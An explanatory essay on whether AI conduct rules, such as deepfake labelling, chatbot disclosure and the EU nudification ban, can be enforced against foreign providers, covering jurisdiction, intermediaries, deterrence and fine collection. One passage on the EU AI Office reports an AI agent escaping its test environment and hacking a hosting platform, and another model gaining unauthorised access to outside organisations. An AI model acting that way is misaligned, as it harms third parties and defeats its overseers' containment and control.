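# Can rules on AI behavior be enforced across borders?

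## What counts as an AI conduct rule, and how AI content crosses borders

An AI conduct rule is a legal rule on what an AI system may say, produce or do to people, or what it must disclose to them. Governments have adopted many such rules in the past few years. China has required labels on synthetic content since September 2025, and India added labelling and traceability duties to its rules for internet companies in February 2026. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* (Sun, 2026) draws on a worldwide tracker of such measures and finds that states have largely converged on what the rules for synthetic media should forbid, but much less on which regulator can make a resistant provider obey.

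A state can write a rule for anyone whose service reaches its residents, and its courts can often hear cases under it. But its power to compel compliance, which lawyers call enforcement jurisdiction, normally ends at its borders. For example, its officials cannot seize a bank account in another country unless that country helps them. So a rule may bind an offshore actor, meaning a provider or publisher outside that state's territory, without changing what the actor does.

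This problem is older than AI. Goldsmith's *Against Cyberanarchy*, an essay from the early years of the commercial web, sets out the sceptics' case with an imaginary bookseller. Digitalbook.com sends *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to two anonymous email addresses, whose owners live in Singapore and London. The sceptics thought such a seller could evade both countries' laws just by sending the file from a place neither could reach.

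### Four examples

The simplest conduct rule is that a machine must not pass for a person. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless a reasonably observant person would find it obvious. In EU law, a provider is whoever develops an AI system and markets it under its own name.

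Article 50 also covers generated media. The provider must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, as robustly as is technically feasible. The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally, must tell the audience when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. For satire and evident fiction, a discreet notice is enough.

Another rule bans sexual images of real people made without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this ban to the AI Act, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers may not market a system intended to make such images, or a general image tool that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make such images,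 so an accidental output is not a violation.

Rules to protect minors from chatbots have more gaps. Britain's Online Safety Act requires any service that publishes pornography, including through a chatbot, to keep children out with highly effective age checks. In January 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, began investigating whether Novi Ltd's generative AI service Joi.com complied with this duty, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026). But Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) said the Act did not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search multiple websites or databases and cannot generate pornography. Such a chatbot could encourage a teenager to self-harm without breaching the Act, leaving Ofcom no duty under it to enforce abroad.

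Rules on training data, testing before release or the security of a model's files govern how a developer builds a model, whereas a conduct rule governs what happens when somebody uses it. EU law keeps the two fairly distinct. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the Article 50 duties, scheduled for August 2026, separately from the requirements on general-purpose models, which date from August 2025. The recitals to the ban on sexual images state that it "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

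Those same recitals name data cleaning and refusal training among the safeguards that might satisfy the ban, so a rule about outputs can also affect how a company trains its model. The regulator still tests the output, though, so finding a breach is often the easy part of enforcing a conduct rule across borders. An official can open a foreign app, type a request and see a breach from her own desk. To check a rule on training, she would need the developer's documents.

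### Four ways across a border

Who is within a regulator's reach depends a good deal on how the content arrived.

When someone abroad posts on a platform with a local office, the regulator will seldom reach that person, but the platform has staff and money in the country and duties of its own. In applying those duties, Ofcom treats AI-generated material that users share the same way as material made by hand. When people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images early in 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images spread, and X then took steps to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom could address the chatbot's conduct on X but could not reach its maker, xAI. Sun reports that Ofcom had concluded xAI was outside its jurisdiction because Grok by itself was not a service on which users share content with each other.

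A foreign website or app that people use directly has no such platform in between. The law may well apply to the provider. The Online Safety Act, for instance, covers search services and services for sharing content if they have a "link with the UK", as Slaughter and May's *Ofcom open letter clarifies how Online Safety Act will apply to GenAI* explains. But the provider may own nothing there. The regulator can usually reach an intermediary instead, meaning a business that the offshore actor needs to reach users or be paid, such as an app store, a bank, a payment company or a host.

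Legal scholars have studied this kind of pressure for decades. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Kraakman asked when the law should hold parties liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from, but might be able to prevent. The usual objection is that such liability is unfair. Kesari, writing about using intermediaries against foreign cybercriminals, points out that these companies may not know about the crime, and that criminals may be working through ordinary people's accounts and computers.

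Enforcement gets harder when a foreign-made file passes from user to user. For example, someone abroad might generate a video that a friend forwards to a family group chat. The provider of the AI tool had the duty to mark the video, but the mark may be gone. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can strip signed records of origin from a file, and that platforms may lose them when they re-encode uploads. A detector can at best show that the video is synthetic, not who made it or with what tool. The people who forwarded it are within reach, but the EU's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Quite possibly, nobody in the country has a duty to disclose anything. If the file passes through a large platform, the regulator can contact the platform,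 but in a private chat it has only the general law, such as criminal law on intimate images.

Finally, a person can run an open-weight model at home. Anyone can download the files of such a model and run them without the developer. After the download, no foreign company is involved and no content crosses a border. There is no account to suspend, and Guan and colleagues observe that tracing through a provider's logs fails when people use open-source tools locally. The regulator can reach the user, and perhaps the site that hosts the files. But a user with purely private motives is again not a deployer, so the EU's ban on using AI for such images does not apply to him. That leaves prosecution under criminal law, which the regulation expressly allows. The developer must correct misuse only by measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The recital mentions open-source releases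 by name, apparently because nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded.

### Three kinds of offshore actor

Enforcement depends on the actor's position as well as the route the content takes. In the best-known classification of actors, the law professor Peter Swire divided them in 1998 into elephants and mice. Elephants are large organisations with major operations in a country. They can withstand pressure but cannot hide, and will probably have to comply. Mice are small and mobile, and can reopen at once after losing a server, or move offshore. Swire (2005), in *Elephants and mice revisited*, adds that it is hard to stop one mouse and that "there is rarely only one mouse".

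Swire's two categories, elephants and mice, are too few for AI services, because mice differ in what they need from a country. Elephants are offshore actors with local assets or staff. Some mice have neither but need revenue from the country. For example, a subscription site that sells sexual images from a state that ignores foreign court orders still has to take card payments from its customers. Other mice need neither assets nor revenue there, such as a hobbyist who uploads a modified model for the esteem of other hobbyists, or a propaganda outfit that a foreign government pays for. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites stayed online when the EU's nudification ban took effect, and that the only one that seemed to have gone was subject to the law of Estonia, a member state.

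Who provides an AI system and how it crosses borders can vary independently. A regulator can easily reach a company with a thousand local employees, but if that company publishes an open-weight model, the regulator cannot reach the copies.

### What people call enforcement

People use "enforcement" to describe four different results. An actor may comply by changing its service for users in the state concerned. It may withdraw from the market, typically by geoblocking, which means refusing users who appear to be in that country. The banned activity may move to another site, supplier or channel, which is called displacement. Or the result may be a penalty on paper, where the regulator announces a fine but the actor neither pays it nor changes anything.

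Official statistics do not clearly separate effective enforcement from penalties that exist only on paper. Katten counts more than 90 platforms under investigation and six fines in under a year of the Online Safety Act, but these figures measure Ofcom's activity rather than compliance. A site that disappears after a fine can look like a success even if it is still operating under a new name. Penalties against large companies can also fail. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but the fine was overturned on appeal in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without a decision on the substance.

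Whether withdrawal is a good result depends on the rule. A ban on sites that digitally undress people in photographs achieves its purpose in a country when such a site leaves. But if a useful chatbot leaves because its provider will not add a short disclosure notice, residents lose a lawful service.

### When complying pays

The economics of crime offers a simple way to think about which result to expect. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people offend when the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gave the usual first approximation of the deterrent as the probability of punishment times the punishment. By this measure, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a certain loss of $100.

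An offshore actor complicates this sum in two ways: the regulator may fail to collect the fine, and an intermediary may cut the actor off. The actor complies when

p(rF + qL) > C

Here p is the chance that the regulator acts, r is the chance that it then collects the fine, and F is the fine. An intermediary cuts the actor off with probability q, and L is the profit the actor then loses. C is the cost of complying, including any income lost by giving up the forbidden feature.

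As an invented example, suppose p = 0.5, r = 0.02, F = £1 million, q = 0.5, L = £2 million and C = £400,000. The fine alone gives an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.02 × £1 million, or £10,000, so the actor ignores it. The threat from intermediaries adds 0.5 × 0.5 × £2 million, or £500,000. The total of £510,000 exceeds £400,000, so the actor complies. The table uses other invented figures, with C fixed at £400,000.

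| Situation | Expected loss from the fine | Expected loss from a cut-off | Total | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No local assets, fine only | £10,000 | £0 | £10,000 | No |
| No local assets, intermediaries also act | £10,000 | £500,000 | £510,000 | Yes |
| As above, but the actor finds a new payment company within a month | £10,000 | about £42,000 | about £52,000 | No |
| Local assets (r = 0.9), fine only | £450,000 | £0 | £450,000 | Yes |
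| Needs neither assets nor revenue (r = 0, L = 0) | £0 | £0 | £0 | No |

In the row with the new payment company, the £2 million is a year's profit, and the actor loses one month of it. Displacement reduces the loss in the formula, so a cut-off deters the actor only to the extent that it cannot replace what it has lost.

Legislators who dislike the result in the top row tend to raise the fine. With these numbers, a higher fine would have to exceed £40 million to work alone, and even that assumes the actor could pay it. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, since he can lose no more than he has. If the actor in the example is worth £200,000, every fine above that sum creates the same expected loss of £2,000. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders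 respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. For offshore actors, the arithmetic also supports raising p, r and q rather than the fine.

Stigler also warns in his essay against punishing minor offenses as severely as serious ones. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Similarly, if an app store removes apps as readily for a missing AI label as for sexual images of real people, the threat of removal gives a provider who has already skipped the label no further reason to block those images.

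The formula compares complying with carrying on but omits withdrawal, which an actor will prefer to complying once C exceeds its profit in the country. It also assumes that intermediaries act only after the regulator does, though an app store or a card network may enforce its own terms unprompted. It leaves out attitudes to risk, reputation and personal liability as well. Risk-averse people are easier to deter, as a reference entry on FindLaw notes, so a nervous founder may comply at odds that a gambler would take. A company that sells to banks and hospitals may fear a public finding far more than the fine attached to it. An executive who visits the country will think differently about a criminal charge against herself than about a penalty on the firm.

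Some actors act on principle. A developer who believes that model files are speech may refuse to take them down whatever the penalty, and many firms obey foreign laws that nobody could enforce against them because they obey the law as a matter of course. If a regulator cannot deter an actor, its remaining option is to keep the content from its residents by having a platform remove a post or internet providers block a site. These measures depend little on the actor's incentives.

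## When a law applies to a foreign AI provider

A law must cover a foreign company before a regulator can fine it or order a platform to act against it. Legislators can extend a law to foreign companies fairly easily, and in the past few years they have claimed very broad jurisdiction in AI laws.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers divide a state's authority into three powers: prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make rules; adjudicative jurisdiction, the power of its courts to hear cases; and enforcement jurisdiction, the power to compel compliance. Suppose Spain bans undisclosed chatbots and a company in Vietnam runs one for Spanish speakers. The ban can cover the company, and a court in Madrid can probably give judgment even if the company doesn't appear. But Spanish officials would break international law if they seized the company's servers in Hanoi without Vietnam's consent.

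The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice upheld the prosecution. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but has wide discretion to apply its laws to events abroad. Turkey was able to try the officer only because his ship had gone on to Istanbul.

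States justify such claims on several grounds, one of which is that conduct abroad has effects at home. In *Alcoa* (1945), a US appeals court held that American antitrust law covered agreements made abroad if the parties intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. Almost any website might affect somebody in almost any country, so courts have often looked for evidence that a site targets local users. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), two consumer contract cases, that a trader does not direct its business at a country just because people there can open its website. Better signs are the site's language, currency and domain name, and phone numbers with an international code.

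The EU's AI Act also applies to a foreign provider when someone uses its AI system's output in the EU, which is a newer ground for applying a law abroad. Read literally, this covers even a provider that has no customers in the EU and doesn't intend to have any.

### Whom the AI Act covers

Article 2(1) of the Act lists the people and companies the Act covers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text on its *Article 2 Scope* page. The examples in this table are invented.

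| Route | Who is covered | Example | Is anyone in the EU answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Providers that market an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU, or put a system into service there | A US company sells Europeans a chatbot subscription | Only if it has an office or representative there |
| (b) | Deployers located in the EU | A Berlin agency uses an American image generator | Yes |
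| (c) | Foreign providers and deployers, if the system's output is used in the EU | A Mumbai studio makes a deepfake for a French advertisement | Often not |
| (d) | Importers and distributors | A Dutch firm resells Korean software | Usually |
| (e) | Manufacturers that sell an AI system with their product under their own name | A Japanese carmaker includes a voice assistant | Usually |
| (f) | Representatives of foreign providers | A Dublin firm acts for a Canadian developer | Yes |
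| (g) | Affected people in the EU | A job applicant whom an AI system has rejected | They have rights here, not duties |

Route (c) has the widest reach. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* explains that legislators included it partly to stop organisations from sending European data abroad for processing and taking back only the result. But its wording covers much more than that. Route (c) applies to AI systems, so the foreign developer of a model that isn't part of a system comes under the Act only through route (a), by placing the model on the European market.

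### An image made abroad and seen in Europe

Suppose a woman in São Paulo uses a Brazilian image generator to make a realistic picture of a famous footballer being arrested, and people in Lisbon later see it on social media. On a literal reading of the EU AI Act, the generator's output has been used in the EU. Slaughter and May warn that a single shared image like this could bring the generator's provider under the Act.

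The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a narrower answer. If the Brazilian company also offers its generator in Europe, route (a) covers it. If it does not, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use in Europe alone should not be enough to impose duties on the company. But the guidelines also allow authorities to treat the picture itself as non-compliant, apparently even when nobody involved had a duty to follow the rules.

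The woman has no duty to label the picture, even though she posted it on social media, because she is a private user. If she regularly earned money from such pictures, she would be a professional and therefore a deployer, and it would matter whether she foresaw an audience in Europe. The guidelines count posting a deepfake on the open internet as directing or authorising its distribution in the EU. On that view, a Brazilian advertising agency that puts an unlabelled deepfake on its public website breaks EU law even if it had no European audience in mind. If the agency had sent the file privately to a client and a stranger had leaked it, the agency would have no duty to label it.

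The social network is not a deployer either, since it only passes on content that others made. The AI Act merely encourages it to preserve marks and labels, though the EU's Digital Services Act gives platforms other duties.

The rule for deployers is hard to reconcile with *Pammer*, where a website's mere availability did not count, and with the AI Act's own recital 22, which refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice may well read the Act more narrowly. Slaughter and May ask how a provider could prove that use in Europe was unforeseeable or unauthorised, because other Commission guidance suggests that a clause in the terms of use may not be enough. In the Lisbon case, probably nobody has a duty. Even if the maker is an agency with a clear duty, it has no office in Europe for an official to visit.

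### Representatives and open-source models

Laws often require foreign companies without a local office to appoint a local representative. Friedl (2025) notes that the AI Act requires this only of foreign providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, and of general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the main high-risk requirements now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so for the moment the duty mostly affects providers of general-purpose models.

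A model provider must appoint its representative in writing before it places the model on the EU market. According to the summary of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, supplies information to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, and cooperates with the authorities. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the mandate and tell the AI Office. The regulator therefore has a local contact and access to documentation, but the appointment does not bring the provider's money into Europe. If the provider keeps refusing to comply, the regulator can also lose its local contact just when the dispute becomes serious.

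Most providers whose only duties are conduct rules do not need a representative in the EU. A foreign company that builds a companion chatbot on somebody else's model must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, but it need not appoint anyone in the EU. The same is true of a nudify service, the kind of app or site targeted by the ban on non-consensual sexual images. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking that ban as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act's heaviest fines can therefore fall on companies that have no one in the EU for regulators to contact.

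Open-source developers get lighter treatment, but the exemption for systems is limited. The guidelines confirm that an open-source AI system must still meet the Article 50 duties on disclosure and marking, as well as the Act's prohibitions. Someone who publishes only a component, such as a model that is not itself a complete system, has no duties under Article 50. If a company turns that model into an image app under its own name, the company becomes the app's provider and must mark the app's images.

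Separate rules apply to general-purpose models. The consultancy BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that a developer who releases one under a genuinely open licence need not keep technical documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A small foreign developer can therefore release such a model without a local contact or a duty to mark images, even if others use it to make unmarked ones.

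### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had formal powers over providers of general-purpose models. It may request information (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101) (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and adds that in serious cases the Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office can also fine a provider for failing to answer a request. Providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

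The EU AI Office's powers seem to have made its approach to providers firmer. In *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported an official's complaint in March 2026 that larger companies were hesitant to share information, even a mandatory summary of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* counts more than 30 recipients.

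The Office then faced a harder case after two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since. In September, a Commission spokesman had already said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit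 Modell-Rückruf*.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the developers had not planned a real-world test, so either side could make a reasonable argument.

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine and no withdrawal. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports an open letter from civil society groups and researchers urging it to move on to evaluations, market removals and fines. Staffing may limit how far it can go. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, while Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

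These first requests concern how developers build and secure models, but other regulators mostly enforce the rules on conduct. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national authorities do most of the enforcement of Article 50. The AI Office enforces it only if one company provides both the model and the system built on it, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. A well-known chatbot from a big laboratory therefore comes under the Office, while an obscure foreign app built on another company's model comes under a national authority. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly notified the Commission of their contact points, so the least prepared regulators may be responsible for the providers that are hardest to reach.

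### Britain and South Korea

Whether Britain's Online Safety Act covers a foreign service depends on the service's users and risks, not on where its output ends up. A service has links with the UK if it has a significant number of users there or if the UK is one of its target markets. It also has links if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to think its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. A Brazilian image generator that nobody in the UK can access has no such links, even if its images circulate there. The Act does not require foreign services to appoint a British representative.

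South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It requires larger foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative. Under the enforcement decree, a company with no Korean address needs one if its total revenue was at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, if its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won, or if it had a million or more daily users in Korea. The maximum fine for not appointing one is 30 million won (about $20,000). That is too small to matter to companies of this size, so the rule relies on their general habit of obeying the law. Smaller foreign services, which Korean officials would have the most trouble finding, don't need a representative.

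### Orders to remove content worldwide

A company may accept that a state's law applies to it but disagree with the state about how much of the world an order can cover. The leading cases concern search results and social media posts, but a court would face the same question with a deepfake.

In *Google v Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven to two that a Canadian court could order Google, which had done nothing wrong, to remove another company's websites from its search results worldwide. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, had accused a former distributor, Datalink, of passing off Equustek's products as its own and using Equustek's trade secrets. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved the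 material to new pages. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would not have stopped the harm. Google had not shown that obeying would break another country's law, and it could ask the court to change the order if it later found such a conflict. A US court later declared the order unenforceable in the United States.

The French data protection authority fined Google €100,000 for applying Europeans' "right to be forgotten" only to some versions of its search engine. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether EU law required Google to remove the links from every version worldwide. It held that Google had to remove them only from the versions for the member states, but also had to take measures to prevent or seriously discourage European users from finding them elsewhere. The court reasoned that many countries either do not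 recognise this right or balance privacy against access to information differently, and that EU legislators had not chosen to apply their own balance abroad. But it added that EU law did not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing those rights itself.

Nine days later, the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*. A Facebook user had called an Austrian politician a "corrupt oaf", among other things, and the Austrian courts found the post defamatory. The Court of Justice held that the EU's E-Commerce Directive did not prevent them from ordering Facebook to remove the post worldwide, along with identical or equivalent posts, because the directive set no territorial limit on such orders. National courts still had to stay within international law, and Facebook did not have to judge for itself whether a differently worded post was equivalent.

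The Australian case, *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), followed the stabbing of a bishop during a church service in Sydney. The online safety regulator ordered X to remove 65 posts showing a video of the attack. X hid them from users in Australia, but users there could still watch the video through a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country. The Federal Court had to decide whether the "reasonable steps" required by Australian law included removing the posts worldwide. It refused to extend a temporary order against X. In the judge's view, a worldwide ban would let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see, and a US court would very probably not enforce it. The regulator dropped the case a few weeks later.

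These rulings conflict less than campaigners on either side suggest. The European decisions mainly set out what EU law requires and permits, and leave much of the choice to national courts. The Canadian judges thought most countries would recognise that selling goods through theft and deception is wrong, whereas the Australian case concerned a video that was lawful to show in much of the world. If courts follow this pattern, a victim who wants a sexual deepfake removed everywhere has a much better case than a regulator who objects to a missing AI label. The orders in these rulings were all addressed to large companies with a lot of business in the country concerned. Datalink, the only small and mobile offender in the four cases, did not comply with the court orders against it.

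### Does a large market make firms comply everywhere?

Supporters of wide legal reach can point out that companies may follow a rule worldwide, without being ordered to, if it applies to everyone who sells into a rich market. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. The argument holds only if the market is large, the company wants to sell there, and separate versions cost more than a single compliant one. A company that can run a second version cheaply will comply only in that market.

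In one example from AI, Anthropic decided to apply its text watermark, a hidden signal in the wording, at the level of the model and therefore worldwide, and explicitly linked the decision to the AI Act. Slaughter and May suggest that computing costs may explain this better than any wish to export European law, because serving different models in different places is often extremely expensive. But the argument depends on such costs. The watermark changes which words the model picks, so it is hard to switch on for one country alone.

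Many conduct rules are much easier to follow in one country than worldwide. A provider can show a disclosure notice, run an age check or filter certain requests depending on where the user appears to be, as X did when it hid the videos in Australia. A large market's rules will therefore probably spread more readily if a company has to build them into the model than if it can comply through the app. This weakens the argument, since much of what governments want from chatbots can be done in the app. Slaughter and May also expect some providers to delay or withhold features in Europe, which would limit Europeans' access to AI without protecting people elsewhere.

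The size of the European market won't make some providers comply with EU rules, even within Europe. A hobbyist who uploads modified models has no European sales to lose. A small company with a few hundred European customers will find it cheaper to refuse them than to comply. A nudify service may want European customers, but it can't offer them a compliant version because the rule bans the product itself. Market size has the most influence on a company like OpenAI, which is among more than 180 signatories of the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content, according to 高. Such a company already has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the EU.

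A state without a huge market may still be able to influence foreign AI developers through deployers, the domestic businesses that use their models. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue that only a handful of states can enforce their rules abroad, but any state can regulate its own deployers without foreign help. Deployers want safer products and someone to share the liability, so they have reason to press developers for both. To regulate the developers themselves, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer suggest that states form coalitions and work through international standards.

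Article 50 does not require the developer of a bare model to provide marking tools, but Slaughter and May report that developers already face demands for them from companies that have built products on their models. A French software firm that must mark its images can choose a supplier that makes this easy. Such firms have less leverage when only one or two developers offer a good enough model, because they have few alternatives. This pressure also depends on there being a local business between the developer and the public. It does not reach a site that sells fake nude pictures directly to teenagers, or a man running a downloaded model at home.

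## Collecting fines and enforcing orders abroad

When a regulator finds that a foreign company has broken a conduct rule, it usually imposes a fine. Whether the regulator collects the money depends mainly on where the company keeps its assets.

### How a regulator collects a fine

Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) describes how Britain collects fines under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and must allow at least 28 days for payment. If a company with British assets misses the deadline, Ofcom asks a court to confirm that the company owes the money. The fine then becomes a judgment debt, and Ofcom can get orders that let bailiffs seize and sell the company's property. English courts can also order anyone in the country who owes the company money, such as a bank or an advertising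 agency, to pay the creditor instead.

Companies with a lot of business in Britain usually pay their fines. According to Ofcom's *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026), the regulator imposed £47.2 million in penalties across all its industries in the year to March 2026 and collected £47.1 million. About 97% of that money came from post and telecoms companies, which could not easily leave the country to avoid paying.

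A company with local assets can still delay paying a fine by appealing. Ireland's data protection authority supervises many of the largest American technology companies. In 2024, the *Irish Independent* found that the authority had collected only a small fraction of the fines it had imposed over five years, according to the privacy association IAPP.

If a company has no assets in Britain, Ofcom can seek the same judgment, but bailiffs have nothing to seize. Ofcom must find out who is behind the company and where the money is, often with help from foreign police and private investigators. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where the company register reveals little. Ofcom then has to serve legal papers on an identifiable person and persuade a court in the country where the money is to recognise the British judgment before local officials can seize anything.

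### Why foreign courts refuse to help

Courts often enforce foreign judgments between private parties. If a British court orders an American firm to pay a supplier, a judge in most American states will normally make it pay. But courts in common-law countries have long refused to collect another country's criminal penalties or taxes. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* (1825) that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

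The usual test for whether a foreign liability is penal comes from *Huntington v Attrill*, which reached both the US Supreme Court and the Privy Council in London in the 1890s. A New York law made directors who signed false statements personally liable for their company's debts, and a creditor pursued one such director in Maryland and Ontario. Both courts held that the liability was not penal in the relevant sense, because it compensated a private creditor and did not punish an offence against the public. Ofcom's fines punish breaches of public duties, and the money goes to the Treasury, so they probably count as penal. In most American states, the legislation on recognising foreign money judgments also expressly excludes fines.

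Judges give two main reasons for the rule. First, collecting a fine is an act of enforcement, so a state's power to do it stops at the border. Second, a court that enforced some foreign penalties but not others would have to pass judgment on foreign governments' policies. Courts could not sensibly enforce all of them either. By late 2024, for example, the penalties that Russian courts had imposed on Google for blocking Russian broadcasters on YouTube had grown to a figure with more than 30 digits.

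Regulators have a better chance when they seek money for victims. In *Robb Evans v European Bank* (2004), an Australian appeal court considered a claim that arose from a US Federal Trade Commission case against fraudsters. They had charged people's credit cards for pornographic sites the cardholders had never visited. The court held that the rule did not bar the claim, because the money was meant for the victims. So a foreign court might enforce an order that an AI company compensate people, even if it would not enforce a fine.

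States can also agree to enforce each other's fines. EU member states do this for many financial penalties, and Australia and New Zealand do it for some regulatory fines. But the main worldwide treaty on judgments, the Hague Convention of 2019, excludes administrative matters, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

An order to do something, such as delete data or add an age check, is even harder to enforce abroad. Common-law courts traditionally recognised only foreign judgments for a sum of money. Canada's Supreme Court relaxed that limit in *Pro Swing v Elta* (2006), but refused by four to three to enforce an Ohio contempt order against a seller of golf clubs, because the majority thought contempt was too close to a criminal penalty.

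### Ofcom's first fines

By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, worth over £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Ofcom had therefore collected about 2% of the money.

That share does not predict how much Ofcom will eventually recover, because most of the fines were recent. In March 2026 a minister counted only £2 million in fines, most of them not yet due, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2026). So Ofcom imposed about £5 million of the total in the seven months before the letter. One fine of £730,000, from 4 September, was due on 2 October at the earliest. Ofcom had begun recovery work on the overdue fines but reported no results in its letter.

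Ofcom had also started with small, risky services, most of them overseas. By the end of June, nine companies that were based abroad or did not state a location had been fined a total of £6.1 million (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and Ofcom could pursue their British assets if they didn't. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to r, the chance of collection in the deterrence condition, for a large AI company. For small sites without British assets, the share of fines eventually collected may not be much higher. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who told MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point "have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money".

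Ofcom's case pages name two providers that paid their fines. Itai Tech Ltd, which operates a nudify site, paid £55,000 (*Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply*, 2025), and First Time Videos LLC, a pornography company, paid £80,000 (*Investigation into whether First Time Videos LLC has failed to comply*), for a total of £135,000. The other nine providers owed more than £760,000 each on average. Perhaps a small foreign company will pay a small fine to end the case.

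### Sites that changed without paying

Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that enforcement was "not just fines or keeping score, but genuinely changing behaviours", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). Ofcom has done much better at changing behaviour than at collecting fines. Dawes told the same hearing that four of the nine sites with unpaid fines had geoblocked Britain and three had changed nothing, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026). The other two had presumably changed in another way, such as by adding age checks. Both providers that paid had also blocked British users. So at least six of the 11 providers, and probably eight, had left the British market or changed their service.

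| Provider | Fines | Response | Paid by 6 October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech (nudify site) | £55,000 | Blocked British users | Yes |
| First Time Videos | £80,000 | Blocked British users; promised age checks | Yes |
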